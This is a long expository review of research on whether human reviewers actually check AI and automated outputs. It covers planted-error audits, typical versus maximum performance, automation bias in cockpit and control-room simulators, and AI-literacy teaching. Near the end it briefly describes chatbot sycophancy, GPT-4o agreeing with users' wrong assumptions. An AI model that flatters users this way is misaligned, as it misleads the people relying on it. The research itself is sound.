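In the last study, 191 adults judged 12 statements, six true and six false, from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each statement came with no source link, a broken link, a link to an irrelevant page or a link to a relevant one. Half of the true statements and half of the false ones linked to a relevant page, and the researchers randomly varied which ones. Participants could answer "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure", and "unsure" never counted as right.

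People who scored one point higher on the scale judged 6.9 percentage points more of the statements correctly, which is less than one extra statement out of 12. The scale accounted for 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 people in the top half on the scale would also be in the top half for accuracy, compared with 50 by chance. The scale accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation in how much participants said they had verified, which they rated from 0 (no statements) to 4 (all of them).

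This is weak evidence that the scale measures willingness to check. The researchers asked people about their checking instead of logging it, so one self-report was predicting another. The scale did predict accuracy, but people can be accurate without checking. When asked how they had verified statements, ten participants gave sources such as their own memory, which the researchers rightly did not count.

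The scale also predicted accuracy best when there was no useful linked page to open. In those cases, participants who scored one point higher on the scale were 10.3 percentage points more accurate on average. When there was a useful page, the difference was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Lau and colleagues infer that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, even though the instructions had told participants that they didn't need search engines or other AI tools. That may be right, but high scorers were also less likely to answer "unsure" when there was no useful page, and this could have raised their accuracy because a guess is right about half the time.

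The verification statements predicted accuracy better than the full scale did when there was a relevant page to read. A score one point higher was associated with accuracy 4.7 percentage points higher, but this explained only 3 per cent of the variation. Questionnaires like this one may help researchers compare large groups, but an employer should not use them to judge whether a particular reviewer checks. In research on AI-literacy teaching, students' self-reports have also failed to predict their behaviour.

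### Recording what reviewers do

Planted errors show what a reviewer lets through, regardless of how careful she thinks she is. The employer knows the right answer in advance, which it rarely does for ordinary outputs. It also needs to include some outputs it knows are correct, or it can't tell whether a reviewer is recognizing errors or is suspicious of everything. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, because if every fake reference has an absurd author name, reviewers will learn to spot absurd names.

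Logs measure checking more directly. Software can record whether a reviewer opened a source before approving a summary, just as experiments in simulated control rooms record which readings an operator looks up before accepting an automated diagnosis. When the summaries contain planted errors, the log provides both factors in the formula. The checking rate comes from the share of planted errors whose sources the reviewer opened, and the detection rate comes from the share of those errors that she then flagged.

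A log of opened sources doesn't show whether the reviewer read them. It also omits checks made on a phone or by asking a colleague. One participant in the chatbot study had verified a statement by asking a friend.

Time spent is an even rougher measure, because a page can stay open while the reviewer does something else. Klehe and Anderson faced this problem in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, when they recorded students looking up prices online. They subtracted time spent on unrelated pages or programs, and time when a student had not moved on the screen for more than 30 seconds. Thirty seconds was the longest anyone in their trial runs had needed to scan a page of prices. A reviewer working through a difficult paragraph could easily stay still for longer, so a publisher that used the same rule would count some of her most careful reading as idle time.

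### Maximum and typical performance

Work psychologists have long studied a similar problem. In 1949, Lee Cronbach divided employers' tests for job applicants into two types. Tests of maximum performance show how well people can do at their best, while tests of typical performance investigate "not what the person can do but what he does". His example of typical performance was whether an employee stays courteous in her daily work, when she is not on her best behaviour.

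Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli applied the distinction to work itself in 1988. They argued that people show their maximum performance when three conditions hold:

1. They know that someone is evaluating them.
2. They have accepted an instruction to do their best.
3. The evaluation is short enough for them to stay focused throughout.

Under these conditions nearly everyone tries hard, so differences in results mostly reflect ability. In ordinary work people choose whether to make an effort, how much to make and how long to keep it up, so results also depend on motivation. The publisher's training test met all three conditions, but her first week of work met none.

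Sackett and his colleagues compared supermarket cashiers' everyday speed and accuracy with their results in short timed tests and found little relation between the two. *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance* (Beus and Whitman, 2012) combined the available studies and estimated a stronger correlation of .42. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, about 64 of every 100 people in the top half for maximum performance would be in the top half for typical performance. A good test result is therefore some evidence of good everyday work, but many people who do well in one do poorly in the other.

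The evidence on causes broadly supports the theory. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, asked MBA students to rate one another's teamwork in ordinary conditions and over a five-day period closer to maximum performance. Tests of knowledge and skill predicted both sets of ratings. Motivation, which the researchers assessed by interviewing students about their past choices and future intentions, predicted only the ratings from ordinary conditions. More able students also tended to be more motivated, with a moderate correlation of .44.

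The price-checking experiment is closer to a reviewer's job. Klehe and Anderson asked 138 students to compare the prices of computer hardware on two retailers' websites for an hour and a half. The task was easy to learn but dull, and it required attention to detail because many products had almost identical names. Eight other students walked out, calling it too boring or too strenuous. The students worked alone on computers with games and unrestricted internet access. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter came in, watched for five minutes and left. If asked, the experimenter said the visit was just to see how they were doing.

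| | Alone, before the visit | Watched | Alone, after the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of performance with knowledge | .33 | .50 | .25 |
| Correlation of performance with interest in the task | .36 | .23 | .39 |

The students worked harder and got more done while someone watched. Knowledge of computers and the web had more effect on how well they did when they were observed, while interest in the task had more effect when they were alone. If reviewers behave similarly, a supervised test will favour the knowledgeable ones, and some of them will do badly in ordinary work because looking up references bores them.

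Students' effort varied even in the watched period, and those who spent more of their time on the task got better results (a correlation of .41). A supervised test therefore measures effort as well as ability, and someone who does badly in it may not have tried. The experiment also lasted only 90 minutes. The gap between watched and unwatched work could be larger among employees who have done a job for years and whose supervisors can affect their careers.

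Asking supervisors which reviewers check carefully would not solve the problem. Sackett and his colleagues found that supervisors' ratings of the cashiers were more closely related to maximum performance than to typical performance. Klehe and Anderson plausibly suggest that this is because people usually know when a supervisor is watching them work.

### Testing the same reviewer twice

A publisher could measure ability and willingness separately by testing each reviewer in both conditions:

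1. During ordinary work, it plants fake citations among the summaries without saying when, and logs which sources the reviewer opens.
2. Afterwards, it gives her a similar set of summaries, tells her that some contain fakes, and asks her to check every one.

The reviewer has to do the ordinary work first, because the hunt would put her on alert. A fair comparison also requires the two sets of summaries to be alike. Sackett, whom Klehe and Latham quote, required the same kind of measure, at the same level of detail and the same point in time, with reliable results in both conditions. For a reviewer, this means the fakes should be equally hard to spot and about equally common in both sets. If half the summaries in the hunt are fake but only one in fifty is at work, she may do worse at work just because fakes are rare there.

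Suppose a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the planted fakes when hunting for them and 24 per cent in her ordinary work. If she checks as well at work as in the hunt, she must be checking 0.24 ÷ 0.80 = 30 per cent of the fakes. That assumption can be tested against the log of the sources she opened. If she opened the sources of 30 per cent of the fakes at work, she checks properly but rarely. If she opened the sources of 60 per cent, she recognised only 0.24 ÷ 0.60 = 40 per cent of the fakes she looked into, half her rate in the hunt. She is then probably skimming, and getting her to read the sources she opens would do more good than getting her to open more.

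To evaluate a course, the publisher would run both tests before and after it, with different summaries each time, and do the same with a group of reviewers who had not yet taken the course. A rise in the hunt score alone would mean the course had taught a skill reviewers weren't using. A rise in the work score, with the hunt score unchanged, would suggest they had become more willing to check.

The gap between the two scores still doesn't show why a reviewer checks less at work. She may not want to make the effort, may not notice which summaries are doubtful, or may not have time because of her quota. Perkins and Tishman faced a similar problem with their pupils, and gave them a hint before asking directly for the missing thinking. A publisher could similarly mark some summaries as doubtful during ordinary work and leave the reviewer free to check them or not. If she opened the sources of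 the marked summaries, her main difficulty would be noticing doubtful ones. If she ignored them too, the cause would more likely be motivation or time, and the publisher could lighten her quota for a week to see which.

### When reviewers know that someone is watching

Observation affects each of these measures differently. An anonymous questionnaire removes most of the reason to exaggerate, but the employer can't match a reviewer's answers to her work.

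Reviewers are supposed to know that the hunt is a test, but knowing this can make them perform worse. Klehe and Anderson scored how efficiently the students searched, for instance by looking up one product at both shops before searching for the next. The students averaged 1.20 while the experimenter watched and 1.37 when they later worked alone. Nerves or distraction may explain the lower score under observation, though it did not differ reliably from the score in the earlier period alone. Hunt scores may therefore somewhat understate anxious reviewers' ability, which would make them look more willing at work than they are.

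Planting errors in ordinary work measures reviewers' willingness to check only if they don't recognise the errors as planted. A reviewer who suspects that this week's batch is a test may check everything in it, or flag anything that looks odd. Her employer could detect the false flags from her results on the sound summaries, but couldn't tell the extra checking from conscientiousness. An employer may still owe its reviewers some warning that it audits their work, but it could announce the audits once and then run them at unpredictable times all year. Reviewers might check more than they would without audits, but the results would reflect how they actually worked as long as the audits continued.

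Logs are the easiest measure to satisfy without doing any checking. Reviewers who know that the publisher counts opened sources can click every link and read nothing. The publisher would notice only by comparing the log with the planted errors and seeing that reviewers opened more sources but caught no more errors.

Observation also doesn't always lead to more checking. The students in the price experiment could see that the task was to find prices, so they found them faster when someone came in. A reviewer whose manager mostly talks about the daily quota might respond to a visit by approving summaries faster.

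## What did training change in simulated cockpits and control rooms?

In simulated cockpits and control rooms, ordering people to check an automated aid did little measurable good. Explaining how people come to rely too much on such aids reduced one kind of error, and so did letting people see the aid fail during practice. But people who had seen one kind of failure became more careful only about that kind. The participants were students, and most of the experiments date from before 2013. The experiments still bear closely on trained reviewers, because the participants clearly knew how to check and some of the researchers logged every check.

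### Telling people to check

Skitka used a NASA computer program that simulates some of the work of flying an airliner. Participants used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched a set of gauges and a map, and had to press the right button when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. An automated aid announced these events and which button to press. Skitka told participants that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and map never did, so they could check the aid by glancing at another part of the screen.

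Her first experiment, with 80 students, shows that people could do this when they had to. Half of them worked without the aid. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and participants who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. The aid also gave six wrong directions, and people followed an average of 3.92 of them. People with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for people without it.

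The second experiment tested training. Skitka divided 144 students into 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews, and gave each crew one of three instructions. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every direction from the aid. The aid again gave six wrong directions and failed to announce six events.

| What the crew heard in training | Wrong directions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
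| You can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| You must check every direction | 3.31 |
| People tend to rely too much on aids and make two kinds of error as a result; you must check every direction | 2.59 |

In Skitka's analysis, crews told about automation bias followed reliably fewer wrong directions than either of the other groups. Crews ordered to check did not do reliably better than crews only permitted to. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member made a difference.

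The advantage of the explanation over the bare order is less certain than this suggests. With 32 crews in each group and the spread of scores that Skitka gives, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 3.31 and 2.59 about one time in seven. Skitka reports a stronger statistical result, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. The gap between the first and third groups is much harder to attribute to chance. The experiment also doesn't show that an order to check is useless, because the figures are compatible with the order having any effect from a slight increase in errors to about one and a half fewer per crew.

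If the explanation did help, it may have given people a reason to make the effort, or it may have taught them how to recognize a bad moment. The experiment can't separate the two. The "Verify" prompt probably failed because it appeared with every direction, right or wrong, and so gave no clue about which ones to doubt. Perkins and Tishman's sheet of prompts gave pupils just as little help in noticing flaws.

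None of the training reliably changed omission errors. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick likewise reported in their 2000 journal article on the experiment that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A wrong direction gives people something to check, but when the aid fails to announce an event, they have to notice it themselves by scanning the gauges while they steer. A publisher's reviewer has a similar problem when a summary leaves out a drug's main side effect, because every sentence in the summary may be true.

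Even the best-trained crews followed 43 per cent of the aid's wrong directions. Skitka counted errors but didn't record whether the crews looked at the gauges, so they may have failed to look, or looked and obeyed the aid anyway.

### A simulator that logs each check

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology directly recorded how people checked an automated aid's diagnoses. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that normally kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits. Occasionally something broke, such as a valve that leaked or jammed. Usually an alarm then went off, and the aid named the cause and proposed a repair. The students could accept the diagnosis or work out the cause themselves. Meanwhile, they had to write down a reading once a minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

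The tank levels, flow rates and graphs that a person needed to test a diagnosis were hidden. Clicking on one revealed it for ten seconds, so the researchers could log what each participant looked at before ordering a repair. They worked out in advance which readings bore on each fault, and calculated

verification score = relevant readings looked at ÷ all relevant readings.

Suppose four readings are relevant to a diagnosis of a leaking valve. Someone who looks at three of them before ordering the repair scores 0.75, and someone who accepts the diagnosis without looking at any of them scores 0. A checking rate would count the first person as having checked, but the verification score also shows that the check was incomplete.

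People can check fewer readings without becoming careless. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured the share of all useful readings that participants looked at and, separately, the share of those strictly necessary to confirm a diagnosis. Over two hours, participants looked at fewer of the useful readings but still looked at about 93.5 per cent of the necessary ones, so they had apparently learned to check with less effort.

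Participants skipped more of the necessary checks when checking took more work. They looked at 97.6 per cent of the necessary readings when a diagnosis required only two. They completed 91.1 per cent of the necessary steps for the most complicated faults, which also required them to adjust the system and watch what happened. Participants skipped the most if their aid would carry out the whole repair once they agreed to it.

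### Hearing about failures and seeing them

All the participants in these experiments were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether seeing it fail would have any further effect. They trained 24 students and then excluded one who had not followed the instructions. On the first day, everyone learned to find and repair faults without the aid. On the second, they practised with the aid on ten faults. The aid worked perfectly for half of the students. For the other half, it failed to report two of the faults, and the experimenter told these students after each practice session how well they had spotted faults.

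The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid correctly reported and diagnosed the first nine, the eleventh and the twelfth. It did not report the tenth or the thirteenth, and it misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Had only heard that the aid could fail | Had also seen it miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings looked up per minute while the aid reported nothing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
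| Missed the first unreported fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Missed the second unreported fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

Seeing the aid miss faults in training made students look up about a third more readings when nothing seemed wrong, and most of them caught the first fault it failed to report. By the second unreported fault, the other group had caught up. Bahner and colleagues note that those students had also been through a failure by then. They seem to have learned much the same lesson from one failure on the job as the first group did from training, but in a real control room the first missed fault might do serious damage.

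These percentages are based on very few people. They imply that 8 of 10 students in the first group missed the first unreported fault and 2 of 9 missed the second, but the group should have had 12 members, and Bahner and colleagues don't explain why the others are missing. Including them would probably not eliminate the difference at the first fault, because even if both missing students had caught it, chance would produce a difference that large only about 4 per cent of the time. But the size of the effect is very uncertain, since the 95 per cent confidence interval is 44 to 97 per cent for the 80 per cent figure and 2 to 52 per cent for the 18.2 per cent figure.

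The extra vigilance did not extend to the aid's diagnoses. Both groups checked about 60 per cent of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and about 74 per cent of all the students followed the false one at the end. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a fairly large difference between the groups. Average scores would have had to differ by about 1.2 standard deviations for it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

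An earlier Berlin experiment, also with 24 participants, found the reverse, which makes the result more believable. Bahner and colleagues reported that participants who had practised with an aid that gave false diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that the aid could fail. In an exploratory analysis, the first group did not watch the system any more closely when the aid reported nothing.

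| Failure seen in practice | More monitoring when the aid was silent? | More checking of its diagnoses? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported faults | Yes | No |
| False diagnoses | No | Yes |

A later experiment supports the same conclusion. Researchers trained 45 people on a simulated control system and tested them a week afterwards. Those who had practised with an aid that missed faults were very prone to automation bias when it gave wrong diagnoses.

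So the training did change what people did when checking was optional. But it seems to have taught them about one function of one machine rather than made them more inclined to look for evidence in general. A general inclination would presumably have made them more careful about the diagnoses too.

Bahner and colleagues consider this selectiveness desirable, since an operator should not distrust a part of a system that works well. They recommend that training include failures of every function that can fail. A publisher following their advice would show reviewers invented references, misreported results and important omissions. Practice with invented references alone might only make reviewers look up references.

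### A larger experiment

The second experiment in the 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues had 88 participants and focused on false diagnoses. All of them had learned to diagnose faults without the aid and had to pass a 45-minute practical test before taking part, according to *Misuse of automation*, an earlier conference paper on the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey. The researchers warned everyone to check every diagnosis. For half the participants, the aid gave a false diagnosis at the very start of the main session. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before another false one at the end.

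| Correct diagnoses before the last, false one | Followed it, with no earlier failure | Followed it, after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

A single early failure therefore went with a large drop in commission errors, but only 11 people made the error. The test Manzey and colleagues used gave a probability below 3 per cent that such a difference would arise by chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives just under 5 per cent.

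Nearly all of the difference also came from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person. The benefit may have worn off, or there may have been too few errors to show it.

The checking results are more encouraging for the longer sessions, which lasted about two hours. People who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, against 92.0 per cent for the others, and the difference showed no sign of shrinking. Their trust in the aid, which they rated before each half-hour block, fell sharply after the failure, but they kept checking even as further correct diagnoses slowly restored it.

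This experiment is the Berlin group's best evidence that seeing a failure can make people check more, but it doesn't show how much such training would help in an ordinary job. Students who had only heard a warning already looked at 92 per cent of the necessary readings, which left little room for improvement. The students had come to a laboratory for a few days, with clear instructions to check and with evidence a click away. Those conditions are closer to the publisher's hunt for fakes than to her reviewer's first week of work. Someone who normally checks far less could gain more from seeing failures, but a daily quota could cancel out that gain.

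Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that over-reliance usually develops over months or years, and that they had to compress it into a few hours. But their simulator was more realistic than most laboratory tasks, and their participants, engineering students, are not very different from control room operators. The results are therefore a better guide to operators than to raters, who may need several minutes to read a source.

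### People who looked and still got it wrong

The logs also show that many people who followed a false diagnosis had looked at all the evidence against it.

| Experiment | Followed the false diagnosis | Of those, had looked at all the evidence needed to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 | about a fifth |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 5 |

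They probably understood the evidence. In the first of the two 2012 experiments, another 14 people diagnosed the same fault without an aid, and 13 got it right, compared with only 24 of the 42 who had an aid. Most people evidently had the skill, but the wrong answer on the screen stopped many from using it, even when they opened the right readings.

People who caught the aid's false diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed that something didn't fit. People who accepted the diagnosis spent their usual time on each reading.

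In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as participants had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, and asked them what they had seen. Of the five who had looked at everything and still followed the aid, four could not correctly recall the evidence. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it had been much lower. The fifth remembered all the contradictory evidence but couldn't clearly explain why he had followed the aid. Only 4 of the 77 people who had rejected the diagnosis could not recall every reading they had checked.

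Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". They found it in only a few people, and a person's memory of a reading may change once they have settled on a diagnosis, so the interviews don't prove that the four never took in what they saw. But the difference in viewing times makes inattention the more likely explanation. The participants had kept up the routine of checking after they had stopped expecting to find anything.

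A reviewer who opens sources in the same routine way might do better if she had to write down what each source reported before seeing the AI's version. Neither Skitka nor the Berlin group tested a remedy like this.

Thorough checking still helped. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who caught the false diagnosis had looked at an average of 89 per cent of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it. The aid had been right about all nine, so some students were already checking more thoroughly than others after the same training, before anyone had caught the aid in a false diagnosis.

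### Can training prevent automation bias?

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that automation bias affects both beginners and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments support this if "prevented" means eliminated. Skitka's best-trained crews still followed more than two of the six wrong directions, and two of Manzey's participants followed a false diagnosis even though they had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis earlier that day.

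If the conclusion means that training cannot even reduce automation bias, it is too pessimistic. In Skitka's study, crews who had been told about automation bias made about a third fewer commission errors than crews who had been told only that they could check. In the Berlin experiments, people who had seen the aid fail checked more. Manzey himself seems to have become more hopeful, since he suggests in a 2012 paper with Reichenbach and Onnasch that direct experience of failures "may provide an effective countermeasure".

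The conclusion is better supported for instructions. Skitka found no reliable benefit from ordering people to check or prompting them on screen. In Berlin, every participant who used the aid had heard a warning, yet between a fifth and three-quarters of those who had never seen it give a false diagnosis followed the first one they saw. The warnings may have lowered the share who did, but the researchers warned everyone who used the aid, so their results can't show by how much.

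The review also concludes that "simple practice" does not overcome complacency. That fits the Berlin results if simple practice means using an aid that works. The students who trained with a perfect aid had as much practice as the others, but it gave them reason to think checking was unnecessary. A training course that shows reviewers only a system's good outputs could teach them the same thing.

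None of these experiments can settle whether training works for professionals, because all the participants were students. The Berlin studies also came from one research group using one simulator, and the two papers about the 88 students count as a single experiment. The 45-person study supports the finding that people become careful about the particular failure they have seen, but estimating how many errors such training prevents would take a much larger experiment.

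Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias largely to attention. They found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. Skitka's participants, for example, were steering with a joystick, and Manzey's had to record a reading every minute. On this view, a trained person may know what can go wrong and be willing to check, yet still miss an error because she is attending to another task.

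## Does teaching people how chatbots fail make them check the answers?

Teaching people how chatbots fail seems to change their knowledge, and often their trust in chatbots, more than how they respond to wrong answers. High-school students who read about ChatGPT's weaknesses rejected more of its good answers but not reliably more of its bad ones. Younger pupils who practised with a chatbot for two hours questioned its answers more often afterwards, although that study had a weaker design. Neither study recorded whether anyone consulted an outside source.

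### Reading about ChatGPT's mistakes

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. They randomly assigned 17 to read a brief description of ChatGPT and what it is good at. The other 19 read a longer version, which also explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, described its limitations with screenshots of it failing at simple maths and inventing facts, and gave tips such as verifying doubtful information in other sources. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the shorter one.

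All the students then tackled eight maths puzzles meant for pupils several years younger. Below each puzzle was a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Students could use that answer or choose from four others. They had no time limit, so they could check ChatGPT's answer by solving the puzzle themselves. Some of its mistakes were obvious. One puzzle gave the ages of four people as 3, 8, 12 and 14, but ChatGPT's working gave one of their ages as 6. Of the 36 students, 21 still used its answer.

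Overall, students adopted 52.1 per cent of the wrong suggestions.

| | Read the short description | Also read about workings and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions adopted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right suggestions rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| d′, calculated from these averages | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The text may have reduced overreliance a little, or not at all. Puppart and Aru report a p-value of .236 for the difference in wrong suggestions adopted, but that figure fits a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test gives about .47. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 27 percentage point drop in the share of wrong suggestions adopted to a 13 point rise. They would have needed about 500 students to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one they observed.

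The rise in rejected good advice is harder to attribute to chance (p = .025). The trained students seem to have become more willing to reject suggestions in general, much like the imaginary reviewer after course A. With so few students, the lower d′ could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the text helped them tell good answers from bad.

A general aversion to ChatGPT fits the results better than Puppart and Aru allow. They doubt that the text produced one, because aversion should have made students reject more of the wrong suggestions too. Students did reject 7 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions, and the confidence interval easily includes 18 points, the increase for right suggestions. The text may have encouraged aversion by warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes unpredictably and sounds confident when it is wrong. Like the "Verify" prompt in Skitka's experiment, this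 warning doesn't indicate which answers to doubt.

Nobody recorded the students' working, but how long they took hints at whether they checked more. Trained students took an average of 1.56 minutes to decide whether to use a suggestion and untrained students took 1.64, so the training doesn't seem to have led to more careful work. Across both groups, slower students adopted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones.

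The teaching may have made students more willing to check, but a lack of skill could have hidden this. When students rejected a wrong suggestion, they chose the right answer only 32 per cent of the time (22 of 69 cases), compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Many students evidently couldn't solve the puzzles, so even those who tried to check might not have found ChatGPT's mistake. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show that people who could check didn't.

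Earlier experiments with short texts had better results. As Puppart and Aru report, Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong advice after reading that an AI system does worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that the results may differ because people trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier studies. Chiang and Yin's result may also differ because their text told people when to be suspicious, while the Estonian text mostly warned that errors could come at any time.

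### Practising with a chatbot

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tried longer and more active teaching with 13- to 15-year-olds at a French middle school. The pupils learned how chatbots produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, and discussed common faults in chatbot answers as a class. Then each small group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it on a chatbot and judged the result. If the answer fell short, the group rewrote the prompt or asked a follow-up question.

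Two days later, the pupils worked alone on six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which they could use or replace with their own. Three prompts were good. The three weak ones left out information the chatbot needed, so they tended to produce vague or incomplete answers. The pupils did not know that the prompts differed in quality. A comparison group that had not attended the workshop did the same problems.

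| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a weak prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a weak prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| d′ for telling weak prompts from good ones | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group was about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question after accepting a weak prompt. Combining this with the share who replaced the weak prompt gives a rough idea of how often pupils did something about it:

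- workshop: 48.5% + (51.5% × 0.592) = 79%
- no workshop: 33.3% + (66.7% × 0.279) = 52%

Their ability to recognise weak prompts, measured by d′, improved much less. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = .15), and in standard deviations it was about a third as large as the difference in follow-up questions. Any of the pupils could also have typed another question without a workshop. Clerc and colleagues conclude that the workshop changed what pupils did about a problem more than it improved their ability to detect one. In Perkins and Tishman's experiments, by contrast, the main obstacle was failing to notice the problem.

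That conclusion is plausible, but the workshop seems to have taught some skill as well. Trained pupils judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Those who asked more follow-up questions also wrote better final answers, while untrained pupils gained nothing from asking more, perhaps because their questions were less useful. Untrained pupils' answers also tended to get worse when they replaced a good prompt with their own, but trained pupils' answers did not. The p-value of .15 for d′ doesn't rule out a substantial improvement in pupils' discrimination, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.09 to 0.59.

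Before the science session, pupils described themselves in two questionnaires, one about generative AI and one about how they monitor their own thinking. Neither reliably predicted what they did with the chatbot, and the correlations with their final scores were .01 and .04. A school that had relied on questionnaires to evaluate the workshop would have concluded that it did very little.

### How far the workshop results can be trusted

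Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop based on the timetable, instead of assigning pupils at random. The two groups gave similar answers to the AI questionnaire beforehand, but they may have differed in science ability or in how they usually behaved in lessons.

The statistical tests also treat the pupils as if each had been assigned separately. Classmates share teachers and influence one another, so 76 pupils from a few classes provide less information than 76 unconnected pupils. If each class had 25 pupils and 5 per cent of the variation in behaviour was between classes, the differences in accepting weak prompts and in final scores could easily be due to chance. The difference in follow-up questions would still be the best-supported result.

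Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but were absent for the test, so Clerc and colleagues had to leave them out. If the absentees were less conscientious than their classmates, leaving them out made the workshop look more effective. But this probably can't explain the whole result, because even if all 27 had asked follow-up questions as rarely as untrained pupils, the rate for the workshop group would have fallen only from 59 to about 51 per cent. Clerc and colleagues also excluded 19 pupils who had not finished all six problems.

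For the publisher's reviewer, the biggest limitation is that the pupils only asked the same chatbot follow-up questions, which doesn't count as checking. Clerc and colleagues say that their workshop and measurements did not cover verifying facts with outside sources. A pupil who learns to keep questioning a chatbot might also become more willing to check other sources, or might feel that the questioning was enough.

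### Was it the practice that made the difference?

The Estonian and French studies differ in too many ways besides practice to show that practice works and reading doesn't. That conclusion would fit the Berlin experiments, in which students who had seen an automated aid fail became more careful than those who had only heard that it could.

| | Puppart and Aru | Clerc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
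| Teaching | About 4 minutes of reading | Two hours of explanation and practice |
| Participants | 36 students aged 18 or 19 | 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 |
| Assignment | Individual, at random | By class, not at random |
| Test | Straight after reading | Two days later |
| Main measure | Using wrong answers | Accepting weak prompts, questioning and judging the answers |

The French pupils had about 28 times as much teaching as the Estonian students, who might also have improved if they had read for two hours. The French pupils were also tested on skills they had practised, since they had spent part of the workshop revising prompts and asking further questions. The Estonian students had read that they should ask ChatGPT the same thing several times and ask for its reasoning, but they couldn't do either in the test because the puzzles came with a screenshot of its answer.

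The studies also measured success differently. A French pupil who asked a pointless follow-up question counted as having acted, while an Estonian student had to reject a wrong answer. If Clerc and colleagues had counted only how often pupils accepted wrong answers, their workshop might have looked less effective. To isolate the effect of practice, researchers would have to randomly assign people to spend the same amount of time either reading about chatbot errors or practising finding them, then give everyone the same test.

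An experiment with adults suggests that changing how people question a chatbot may not improve their decisions. For *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) recruited 60 people with little chatbot experience. They ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then made a final choice. They did this twice before watching two training videos and twice afterwards.

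Everyone first watched a video on AI literacy, which included a warning about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users even when the user is wrong. A second video, chosen at random, gave either five general tips on writing prompts or five strategies against sycophancy. The strategies included leaving one's assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

After participants had the training against sycophancy, the chatbot was less likely to repeat their wrong items in the same positions. But it carried over just as many wrong items, and the participants' final rankings were no more accurate. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that training in AI literacy and prompting may not be enough alone. Since every participant had some training, the experiment can't show whether either video was better than no training. The training also concerned errors that users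 pass on to a chatbot, whereas the publisher's reviewer mostly deals with errors already in the summary.

### What people know and what they intend

Larger trials show more clearly that brief teaching can change knowledge and attitudes. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to watch an animation, look at a set of images or see neither. The materials explained ChatGPT's limits and which health questions are riskier to ask it. The analysis covered 592 people.

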